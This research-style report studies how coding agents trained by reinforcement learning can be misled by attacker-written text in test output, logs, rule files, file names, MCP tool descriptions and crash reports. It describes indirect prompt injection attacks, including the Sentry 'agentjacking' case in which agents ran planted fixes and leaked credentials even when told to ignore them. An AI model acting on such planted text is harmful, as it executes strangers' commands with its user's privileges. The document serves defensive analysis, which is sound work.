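# Robustness of RL-trained coding agents to attacker-controlled observations

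## What a coding agent sees and who can write it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a computer. It reads and edits a project's files and runs commands until the model ends the task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. For code, the grade usually comes from running tests.

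During RL training, compiler output, test results and logs are generally accurate. When the agent later works for a user, an attacker may have written some of the same kinds of text. An agent is robust to attacker-controlled observations to the extent that it still does what its user asked and gets the facts right despite attacker-written text.

### The agent loop

Every such product runs some version of the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The program first assembles a prompt, a long text that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the local machine, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If the model returns a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output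 to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

An observation is a piece of text that comes back to the agent from outside, and an observation channel is the route it arrives by. Execution feedback is what running code returns (test results, error messages, printed output). An observation channel is attacker-controlled if an attacker can write or change all or part of its content.

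Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a line that the agent read in the third round is still in the prompt in the thirtieth, unless the history has grown too long and the program has replaced it with a summary. The prompt also has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Codex labels messages by role, and the roles rank how much weight the content should carry, but the model receives labels and content as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, traces the whole family of attacks to the fact that a language model processes instructions and data through the same neural pathway. Whether the model treats instructions and data differently depends on what it has learned.

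### One bug fix, channel by channel

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) traces a repair in Django, a Python web framework. A function was supposed to reject arguments of the wrong type, but the agent's first patch checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so the function accepted an empty list. A test that expected an error for an empty list failed. The agent read the failure and changed one condition. The program around the agent, which runs the tests in this system, then reran the test on the new patch, which passed, and submitted it.

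Suppose a developer at an ordinary company asks an agent to fix a similar bug. The company has a public issue tracker, third-party packages and a connection to a monitoring service. The table covers the agent's work from the first prompt to the end.

| Observation channel | When the agent meets it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | In the first prompt | Whoever runs a connected tool server or publishes an extension that the developer installs |
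| Issue text | On reading the task | On a public project, anyone with an account |
| Repository files, including file names | While looking for the bug | The project's contributors, and the authors of every package or template it has copied in |
| Compiler errors | On building the program | The compiler prints them, but it quotes source lines and names, and build scripts can print messages of their own |
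| Test output | On running the tests | The authors of the tests, of the code under test and of its dependencies; on a shared test server, also whoever controls the server |
| Logs | On diagnosing a failure | Anyone who can make the software record something, often an outside user whose requests end up in the log |
| Service replies | On calling another system | The operator of the service, and anyone who can deposit data in it |

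The attackers in the right-hand column differ in strength. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found in each at least one channel through which an outsider could plant text. The strongest attacker in the study controls the developer's whole working folder and can write a rule file, which holds standing guidance that the agent adds to every request. All eight agents read rule files from that folder, seven of them without notifying the user. A weaker attacker controls only one third-party module inside an otherwise clean project. Three of the eight agents automatically put the list of file names into the prompt, so this attacker can plant a sentence in a file name without anyone opening the file. The weakest attacker controls no files and has to wait for the agent to fetch a web page or an issue. Tool descriptions are harder to exploit because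 the developer must first connect the malicious server. Once it was connected, all eight agents accepted descriptions supplied through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for linking agents to outside tools, and put them in the prompt without further notice.

Colleagues and partner firms can also write what a coding agent sees. Fu, Wu et al. (2026), in *CARI*, consider a development team whose backend, test system and deployment service belong to different people, one of whom is malicious or has lost control of a machine. They distinguish the authority to report from the authority to act. A test service is entitled to report that a test failed because a file on the developer's computer has the wrong permissions, but not to change those permissions. The developer's agent can change them, and agents routinely turn diagnoses into commands, so a few words in a failure report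 can cause changes that the service's own access does not allow.

### State, observation and policy

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything that is true of the project and the machine at a given moment, including the contents of every file, whether the patch is correct, and which process printed which line. The agent never sees the state itself, only observations that each carry some information about it, a condition called partial observability. The policy, which in a coding agent is the language model, maps the history *h* (the task, the earlier actions and all the observations) to a probability distribution π(*a* | *h*), from which the agent draws its next action *a*. Tao and colleagues describe their repair agent in essentially this form, with each new patch drawn from a distribution that depends on the issue, the retained history, the last patch and the last test result.

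The true state does not appear in π(*a* | *h*), so the policy cannot distinguish between two situations with identical histories. For example, the patch may be right and pass the test in one situation, while in the other the patch is wrong and a tampered test system prints the same pass message. The policy assigns the same probabilities to the same actions in both, however good the model is. The agent can do better only by taking a further step whose outcome would differ between the two, such as calling the function by hand or reading the test system's source code. Training can affect whether it takes that step. The theory of state-adversarial decision processes starts from the same gap between the state and what the agent sees of it.

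Partial observability can cause problems even without an attacker. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined bug fixes that official tests had rejected. In 81% of the failures where Claude Code had tested its own patch, at least one of its test runs had passed. For Codex, the figure was 100%. The pass messages were accurate, but the tests had checked the wrong thing.

### Planted instructions and false results

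An attacker who controls a channel can use it to plant an instruction or to return a false result. A planted instruction is text in an observation that tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for, such as a log entry with an instruction to run a certain command. The literature calls this attack indirect prompt injection. A false result misreports a fact and contains no instruction. For example, a failed test appears as passed, or a program's printed output shows the wrong number.

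Planted instructions and false results need different defences. A planted instruction is in principle recognisable by its form, and an agent could follow Maloyan and Namiot's rule to treat tool responses as untrusted data and never as commands. That rule does not help against a false result, which looks exactly like the data it replaces and can be exposed only by checking the fact itself. In practice the two overlap, because genuine error messages often recommend a remedy, such as installing a missing package, and a user who asks for a bug fix usually wants the agent to follow such advice when it is good.

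This report excludes attacks in which the attacker writes or alters the user's own prompt, known as direct prompt injection, and attacks that tamper with the model's weights or training data. Maloyan and Namiot set similar limits in their threat model, where the attacker cannot change the system prompt, intercept the channel between user and agent, or reach the user's machine except through what the agent exposes. Rule files are harder to classify. Lee and colleagues count them as direct injection, since their text enters every request as guidance, while Maloyan and Namiot count them as indirect. This report treats them as an observation channel because they are files from outside and an attacker can write them without touching the user's request.

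Each form of attack has its own measure. For planted instructions, it is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count a success when the editor executes the unauthorised terminal command, and a failure when it ignores the text or refuses. They tested 314 planted instructions in rule files on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, running models from 2025, and measured success rates between 41% and 84%. They had turned on the setting that lets the editor run commands without asking, as many developers do, so the rates describe what the model will attempt without human approval. A confirmation prompt would presumably have stopped some of these commands.

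The adoption rate is the share of trials in which a false result shown to the agent ends up in its final answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures it for code execution by letting the agent's program run normally, replacing every number in the output with a wrong one, and checking which number the agent reports. Yang and colleagues count only the cases in which the wrong content reached the agent. A high adoption rate is harder to interpret than a high attack success rate, because an agent that runs an attacker's command has plainly failed its user, while trusting a tool such as a calculator is normally reasonable. They therefore also compute the rate separately for questions that the model answers correctly without any tool.

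### Could the agent ignore execution feedback?

Fu and colleagues reject the simplest defence, ignoring everything that running code returns, because interpreting failing tests and service errors is part of routine software development. They do not measure this, and for one important kind of work the measurements are less clear than one might expect.

Agents do use test feedback. Across 7,745 public records of agents fixing bugs, Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. They then took 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public Python projects, told the agents not to run project code, and left its dependencies uninstalled. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) solved on average 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks than when they could run tests freely, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study found no large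 loss, but only one of its six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of five points or more, and a stricter block on Claude Code reduced its solve rate by four points. Most of these bugs can apparently be fixed by reading the code carefully, and in more than half of the cases the two commercial agents made a single edit and stopped.

Poor feedback can harm an agent's performance even when no attacker is involved. Tao and colleagues tested one repair agent and changed only the source of its tests. Without tests, it solved 61.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of the same collection. With tests written by a model of its own size, it solved 57.3%, and with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, it solved 65.3%.

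The remaining case against ignoring feedback is narrower but still solid. Some facts exist only when software runs. An agent cannot learn from source code alone why another team's service rejected a request or why a deployment failed on one machine, and Lin and colleagues themselves say that performance tuning and the analysis of security flaws may require execution. Blocking execution also leaves the other channels open to attackers, since the agent still reads issues, files and tool descriptions.

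### Agentjacking

In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* disclosed an attack on coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from software in use. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their page code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can use the key to submit reports, but not to read them. An attacker copies the key and submits a fake crash report containing an instruction that resembles Sentry's own advice on resolving an error. When a developer later asks an agent to deal with the open errors, the agent fetches the reports through Sentry's MCP server and runs the supposed fix with the developer's privileges. This can expose access keys, passwords and the addresses of private code without the attacker having to break into any system.

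Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations that were open to such reports. These organisations were exposed but not necessarily compromised, because the attack also needs a developer whose agent is connected to Sentry and free to run commands. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on the injected errors in controlled tests. The Hacker News (2026) gives a success rate of 85%, but says the tests covered over 100 organisations rather than agents. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when they were told to ignore it. Sentry acknowledged the problem, called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one specific string.

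The case shows that a stranger can write to a channel developers depend on, and that agents will act on what they find there. It does not show that the agents acted on the text because it came through that channel. The 85% rate covers only crash reports, and the same agents might have followed the same text in a README file.

### The question and its two claims

Does training on execution feedback make coding agents systematically exploitable through the channels they learned to rely on? This question combines two claims. The first is that agents trust some channels more than others, so the same text influences an agent more when it arrives as, say, test output than when it appears in a document. The second is that reinforcement learning produced this trust by rewarding agents for acting on test output and error messages. Evidence for the first claim is not by itself evidence for the second,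 because the model could have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning, from human writing about programming in which people mostly believe error messages and do what they suggest.

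## What training on execution feedback teaches about observations

Reinforcement learning can teach agents to trust test output only if it rewards behaviour that depends on that trust. It probably does, although some details of current practice discourage such trust.

### One training step

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe for training a coding agent. It starts with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which receives a bug report and a copy of the project. The model attempts the task eight times, each time in a fresh, isolated sandbox where the agent loop runs as it would for a user. After each attempt, the training system runs hidden tests on the project as the agent left it. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

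The next step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an attempt did than the other attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, computes the advantage of attempt *i* as

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *rᵢ* is the reward of that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has −0.58. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each success gets 0.58 and the one failure gets −1.73. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is common. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, 44.7% of the groups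 were of this kind in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last.

Finally, the training system updates the policy. It changes the model's weights so as to increase

Σᵢ *Aᵢ* Σₜ log π(*aᵢₜ* | *hᵢₜ*)

where *aᵢₜ* is the *t*-th token (word fragment) that the model wrote in attempt *i*, and *hᵢₜ* is everything that stood before it. Tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable in their context, and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. GRPO also limits how far these probabilities can move in one update. Du and colleagues use a variant, GSPO, that applies the limit to whole attempts, but they compute the advantages in the same way.

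Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update contains no information about which steps helped. If the agent reads an error message, changes the line it names without verifying the message, and the attempt succeeds, the update makes acting on such messages more probable, along with everything else the agent did in that attempt.

### The model reads observations but does not learn to predict them

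The record of an attempt mixes text the model wrote with text the environment returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, describes the usual practice of computing the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Tool results and retrieved passages are masked, meaning they are left out of the loss, but they stay in the context, so later actions can still depend on them.

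*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, explains that without the mask, the update would include tokens the model never chose, and the model would learn to reproduce whatever rows the database returned. In an early comparison on models that use a search engine, *Search-R1* (2025) found that masking made training more stable and improved the results.

The model therefore gets direct practice at choosing an action after seeing a test run's output, but not at predicting that output. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by computing how much probability its own models assigned to the actual output of each command in 2,168 records of a stronger model working in a terminal. Ordinary GRPO training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but barely changed its ability to predict the output.

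An agent that expects a certain output has a chance of noticing when something else appears, such as a network failure after a change to a date function. GRPO alone does little to teach agents to predict output. ECHO, proposed by Shrivastava and colleagues, adds terminal output to the loss, which sharply improved prediction. Better prediction might make an agent harder to deceive, but their experiments measure prediction and task success, not resistance to false output. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) also trains on observation tokens, which are usually left out of the loss, and finds that this changes how agents explore during later reinforcement learning. At one model size, two methods reached the same reward even though one kept making more varied choices.

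### Hidden tests and visible tests

Test results enter training through the reward channel and the observation channels. The reward channel gives the training algorithm the results of the hidden tests. The observation channels give the agent the output of any tests it runs itself, and only these channels remain after deployment.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) built this separation into one of the first systems to train a language model on the text of execution feedback. The model writes a program for a competitive programming problem, and the system runs it on a few public tests. If one fails, the model sees the failure message and tries again, for up to three attempts in all. The reward is 1 if all public and private tests pass and −1 if any fails, with a penalty of 0.2 for a reply that contains no valid code. The private tests stop the model from earning reward by copying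 expected outputs from the failure messages. Training used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward rather than with a group of attempts.

Training changed how the models used feedback. Before training, Llama 3.1 models often resubmitted the same program even when the feedback identified the error. Feedback did not help the 8-billion-parameter model, which solved 11.8% of the test problems with three independent tries and 10.5% with three tries and feedback. After training, it solved 16.0% with feedback, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 27.5% to 40.1%. When Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model the same way but withheld the feedback, it solved only 10.9%.

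When the trained models received failure messages from an unrelated problem, they repaired far fewer errors, so they were responding to the content of the messages, as they were trained to do. The experiment does not show that they trust the messages too much, since any programmer who uses error messages well will do worse with irrelevant ones.

RLEF directly rewarded trust in reports of public test failures, because a program that failed a public test could not earn a reward of 1. Tao and colleagues similarly tied the reward to the feedback when they trained their repair agent. A patch that failed the test whose feedback the agent had been reading earned 0.1, whatever the official tests found. Normally that test came from the official set, so the rule was harmless. In one variant, however, a model wrote the tests, and a correct patch that failed a bad test still earned only 0.1. That variant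 finished with 70.9% of tasks solved, compared with 72.6% with official tests.

In Du and colleagues' recipe, the reward depends only on the hidden tests. If the visible tests were often wrong, attempts that followed them would fail the hidden tests more often, and training would favour attempts that didn't follow them. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent to trust or distrust its observations, depending on how well they predict the reward.

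### From patch similarity to running code

Reinforcement learning on code can be done without execution feedback. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) were the first to apply reinforcement learning at scale to real software projects. Their model ran no code during this training, so any trust it had in test output came from elsewhere. They collected bug fixes from GitHub and put the issue and the relevant files into the prompt. The model wrote a patch, and the reward was its textual similarity to the patch the developers had accepted, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a badly formatted answer. They used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. The resulting Llama 3 model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

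By 2026 the usual approach was to train agents in working environments, often inside the program that users run. Du and colleagues trained separate versions of their model inside Claude Code and two open-source agent programs, OpenHands and OpenCode. Solve rates on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.4% to 68.2% with Claude Code, from 64.0% to 70.4% with OpenHands, and from 57.2% to 66.6% with OpenCode. The average OpenHands attempt grew from 47 rounds of the agent loop to 83 during training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial model trained with the same tools as the finished product, on tasks that imitate real user sessions as closely as possible. Such training gives the model far more practice than RLEF at acting on output from compilers, tests and logs, in the same format used in deployment.

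### The argument from honest feedback to learned trust

The case for reinforcement learning as a source of vulnerability rests on three premises.

Feedback in training is trustworthy because nobody forges the test output in an ordinary training sandbox and developers work hard to remove accidental errors. Du and colleagues package each task's software dependencies in advance, so that tests don't fail because a download server is down, and they exclude attempts that end in an infrastructure failure.

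The second premise is that acting on the feedback raises reward. The RLEF experiment that withheld feedback is good evidence for this, at least for small models and self-contained problems.

The third lesson is that checking whether a report is true takes extra steps and rarely changes the result. Nearly all failure messages in training are accurate, so an agent that checks one usually uses several steps to confirm what it had already read. Those steps count against a limited number of rounds and, under some training recipes, directly lower the reward.

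If all three hold, attempts that act on reports at once do at least as well as attempts that check them first, and training makes immediate action more probable even if no one explicitly rewards trust. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the general effect with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but some actions also carried a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. If no action carried the trait, its frequency could not change. Similarly, if a model never questions a test report in any of its attempts, training cannot reinforce checking, even where checking would help.

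Training can also increase some kinds of checking. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the agent looked at twice as many files before its first edit. The three premises therefore don't show that reinforcement learning makes agents careless. But rereading an edited file checks the agent's own work, and it works only if the file viewer's output is accurate, so an agent can become very thorough in this sense without ever checking who wrote the test output.

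The argument applies most directly to false results. Extending it to planted instructions requires assuming that the agent has learned to follow the recommendations in a message as well as believe its contents. This is plausible, since attempts that apply the fix named in a genuine error message tend to pass. But it is a separate habit, and an agent trained in a sandbox with all dependencies installed has fewer chances to learn it.

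### A worked example

How much trust is appropriate depends on how often reports are false. Suppose an agent's patch is correct with probability 0.7 and the tests are 99% accurate, whether the patch is right or wrong. A test run reports a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patch is nevertheless correct is

(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

If an attacker forces a failure report in 20% of test runs and leaves the rest alone, a correct patch produces a failure report with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, and a wrong patch with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.992. The same formula then gives about 0.33.

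Suppose checking a report carries a penalty of 1 unit and always reveals whether the report is true, while acting on a false report, for instance by rewriting a correct patch, carries a penalty of 10.

| After a reported failure | Training | Deployment with attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the patch is correct | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| Expected loss from acting at once | 0.23 | 3.3 |
| Cost of checking first | 1 | 1 |

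In training the agent should act at once, because the loss from checking is more than four times the loss it prevents on average, but in deployment it should check. The history can be identical in both cases, so unless something in the text reveals the attacker, an agent that has learned the best response for training will also act at once in deployment, and lose 3.3 instead of the 1 it would have lost by checking.

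With these illustrative numbers, checking is worthwhile when more than one in ten reported failures is false, because the loss from acting on a false report is ten times the loss from checking. An attacker can push the share of false reports above that threshold by forging about 4% of test runs. Even without an attacker, the share exceeds the threshold if the agent's patches are correct more than about 92% of the time, although most failure reports are still true. Training that makes an agent better at fixing bugs should therefore, in principle, make it more sceptical of failure reports.

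If the attacker instead forges a pass in 20% of runs, a patch that has passed is wrong with probability 0.08. The expected loss from accepting it is 0.82, slightly less than the loss from running a check. A faulty patch in a payment system would cause a loss far greater than the 10 units assumed here, which would make the check worthwhile.

The example also assumes that the attacker cannot forge the result of the check. If the attacker controls the test system, rerunning the test will return the same forged result. A useful check has to go through a channel that the attacker does not control.

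### Flaky tests and faulty environments

Real test suites are less reliable than those in the example because some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail at random even when the code has not changed. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. If most of these flaky failures are false alarms, the one-in-ten threshold falls within that range, and an agent trained on the worst of these projects would have good reason to check.

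Training pipelines tend to remove the unreliable feedback that could teach an agent to doubt its observations. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) admits a task to training only if its tests give the same results in three runs, a filter that discarded 166 tasks, or 6.8% of one collection. For the few tasks whose tests need the internet, the system records the replies once and replays them in every later attempt. A little randomness remains, mostly from the order in which the computer lists files. Du and colleagues exclude between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent program, because of timeouts and failed set-ups. These measures are sensible because random rewards make for poor training, but they also make the training environment more trustworthy than an ordinary company's test server.

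Any flaky tests that get past the filters would teach an agent only a limited kind of caution, because the natural response to a flaky test is to run it again. Rerunning exposes a random error but not a forged result that repeats.

Faulty tests are harder to filter out than flaky ones, because they give the same wrong answer every time. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken, some because their tests reject correct patches. That is a benchmark and not a training set, and Du and colleagues found a specific fault in the checking code of only about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected. What a faulty test teaches depends on where the fault lies. If only the visible tests are wrong, the hidden tests will reward agents that override them. If the hidden tests share the error,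 the agent earns its reward by satisfying a wrong test, and learns to follow tests even against the evidence of the code. (An attacker could introduce such faults on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

Some training observations are simulated. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a terminal would print, then trains agents on its predictions instead of a real terminal. The simulator will sometimes be wrong, and an agent could learn from this to doubt its terminal, but only if the reward comes from something other than the simulation. In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a survey of training environments, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note that simulated tools save money but are less realistic. They also describe how agents developed on static screenshots fail on real computers when a window pops up unexpectedly. These failures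 are accidental, but as in the argument about trust, they happen because the agent has had no practice with a condition that its training environment left out.

Training on accurate observations can also teach an agent some caution. In one task from Cursor's internal benchmark, the agent has to diagnose a failure caused by a fault in a build tool, using production logs that also contain unrelated warnings. Training on similar tasks would reward an agent for not pursuing every warning. It would learn that a log entry may be irrelevant, but not that someone may have fabricated it.

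### The price of a check

The third premise, that checking is penalized, holds much more strongly in some training recipes than in others. Du and colleagues' reward has no penalty for length, so their agents are not penalized for an additional check if it fits within the limits on rounds and tokens. Their agents' attempts became much longer during training.

Cursor does charge for length. The penalty is

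*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *x* is a weighted sum of the tokens the model writes, the tokens its tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of rounds, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Running a test to verify a suspicious report adds to almost every term. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, one more unit of effort costs ten times as much at the start of a task as it does after 99 units. Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and patience with hard ones. If the penalty discourages checking, it should do so most on short, easy tasks.

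Tao and colleagues discourage extra effort in another way. Their repair agent receives a reward of 1.5 if its first patch is correct and 1.0 if the patch needed revision. Their test-writing agent loses half of any positive reward if it takes over eight more rounds than the shortest attempt that earned the same reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify even a tiny penalty. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed, but one runs an additional check that lowers its reward from 1 to 0.99. The mean is 0.9975 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed the task. Cursor dropped the division because it found that this gives small differences in behaviour far too much weight when all attempts are equally correct. Combining a length penalty with the original formula would severely punish checking on tasks that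 the model already solves reliably.

### What the model had already learned

Even if all three premises hold, reinforcement learning may only have strengthened a habit the model already had. *DeepSeekMath* offers some support for this. Its reinforcement learning increased how often the most common answer among several samples was correct, but not how often at least one sample was correct. Training apparently made the model choose better among answers it could already produce. For Composer 2, however, Cursor found that both the average score and the best of several attempts improved.

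The evidence on trust is mixed. Many models absorb human habits from writing about programming, then go through a stage of imitation before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues first trained their test-writing agent on 5,000 records of a stronger model at work, and in their runs the reward stayed low and erratic without that stage. An agent trained on such records can learn to trust tool output as much or as little as the stronger model does before reinforcement learning begins.

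The Llama models in RLEF had been trained on plenty of programming text but still often ignored error messages. Pretraining may have taught them what error messages mean, and reinforcement learning may then have taught them to act on the messages reliably. Those models date from 2024, however, and newer ones have often had much more practice as agents before this stage. If reinforcement learning on execution feedback creates trust in that feedback, then a model trained like SWE-RL, which saw no test results during reinforcement learning, should be harder to mislead with a false test result than a comparable model trained like RLEF.

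## Attacks on what a policy observes

Researchers were attacking the observations of trained policies years before language models worked as agents, starting with video games and simulated robots. That work produced a precise model of an adversary who changes what a policy observes but not the true state. Much of the theory applies to coding agents, but most of the guarantees do not, because an attacker who can write text has far more freedom than one who can adjust pixels.

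### Small changes to Atari screens

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained neural networks to play four Atari games with three reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, TRPO and A3C. Each policy received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and returned weights over the possible joystick moves. After training, they altered every image slightly before the policy received it. The alteration was

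η = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

where *x* is the image, θ the network's weights, *y* its output, and *J* a loss that rises as the network's favourite move becomes less likely. The gradient shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and the attack shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. One such shift does almost nothing, but the input has 28,224 pixels and all the shifts push the same way.

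With ε = 0.001, the score often fell by half or more. An 8-bit image cannot store so small a change, because its brightness steps are about four times as large. Another version of the attack concentrated the change on a few pixels, and in Pong it drew a fake ball below the real one. Without the victim's weights, an attacker could still lower the score in most games by computing the changes on a different policy for the same game. The drop was smaller, especially if that policy had been trained with a different algorithm.

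In independent work on Pong, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that random noise had to be far stronger than a computed alteration to do comparable damage. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 times per game, did little harm, but altering about 120 frames was very effective when they chose frames where the policy's own estimate of future reward was high. An attacker who times alterations well therefore needs few of them.

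Kos and Song then retrained the policy on altered frames. It learned to withstand this attack, even when the attack was stronger than in retraining. But when they mapped which move the policy chose for images close to a given frame, the map was still divided into small regions of different moves, if anything smaller than before, so they warned that other attacks might succeed.

### The state-adversarial decision process

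Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An SA-MDP adds an adversary ν and a perturbation set *B*(*s*), which contains the observations that the adversary can substitute when the true state is *s*. Each step then runs as follows:

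1. The adversary sees the true state *s* and picks an observation *ŝ* from *B*(*s*).
2. The agent sees only *ŝ* and draws an action *a* from π(*a* | *ŝ*).
3. The environment pays the reward and moves to the next state according to *s* and *a*.

For example, if an attacker falsifies a car's GPS reading, the car steers by the false position, but its true position determines whether it hits a wall.

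The value of a policy in state *s* is the total discounted reward it can expect from there. Under the worst adversary the value satisfies

*Ṽ*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* ∈ *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *ŝ*) Σₛ′ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*Ṽ*(*s′*)]

The false observation *ŝ* appears only as the policy's input, while rewards and transitions depend on the true state. If *B*(*s*) contains only *s*, this is the ordinary value equation.

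The model differs from the partial observability of the agent loop in that an adversary chooses each observation error, knowing both the state and the policy. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), errors instead have fixed probabilities, like those of a noisy sensor.

### Attacking is easier than defending

If the policy is fixed, finding the best adversary means solving an ordinary MDP. The policy is part of the adversary's environment, the adversary's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. By standard MDP results, a deterministic best adversary exists, and repeatedly applying the equation above converges to the policy's worst-case value. An attacker who cannot do this calculation can learn the attack by trial and error with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

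*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy, but that finding the best defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, even approximately. The attacker in this model can also have a goal other than making the victim fail, such as making it follow a particular target policy. This describes someone who plants an instruction better than a model in which the attacker only wants the victim to fail.

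### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show what goes wrong for the defender. Three states form a ring, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

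| Policy | Value without adversary (states 1, 2, 3) | Value under the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The policy that is optimal without an adversary earns zero reward when an adversary controls its observations. In state 1, the adversary shows the agent state 2, so the agent stays. In states 2 and 3, the adversary shows it state 1, so it moves. Every other deterministic policy that reacts to its observations also earns zero, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action.

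No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy in all three states. Always moving does worse than it in every state, and always staying does worse in state 1. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one.

The coin is not optimal either, because always staying earns 100 in states 2 and 3. A policy that was best in every state would have to match that 100, which requires always staying, but always staying earns nothing in state 1. No memoryless policy in this example is best from every state, so the defender has to decide which states matter most.

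Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would remove the conflict. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same example to prove that it does not. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move once and then stay forever, which earns 100, and an agent that knows it starts in state 2 can just stay. No single policy does both, because the adversary can show the same observations from either start. But if the probabilities of the starting states are known, there is a best policy with memory and a best adversary against it.

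Memory can help either the agent or the adversary. In a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway, Kaplowitz and colleagues calculated that the agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with an adversary when neither player had memory, and 0.817 when both did. In a small game they designed, giving both players memory reduced the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. Exact solutions are practical only for short problems, because every two extra steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30.

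### A bound, and a penalty derived from it

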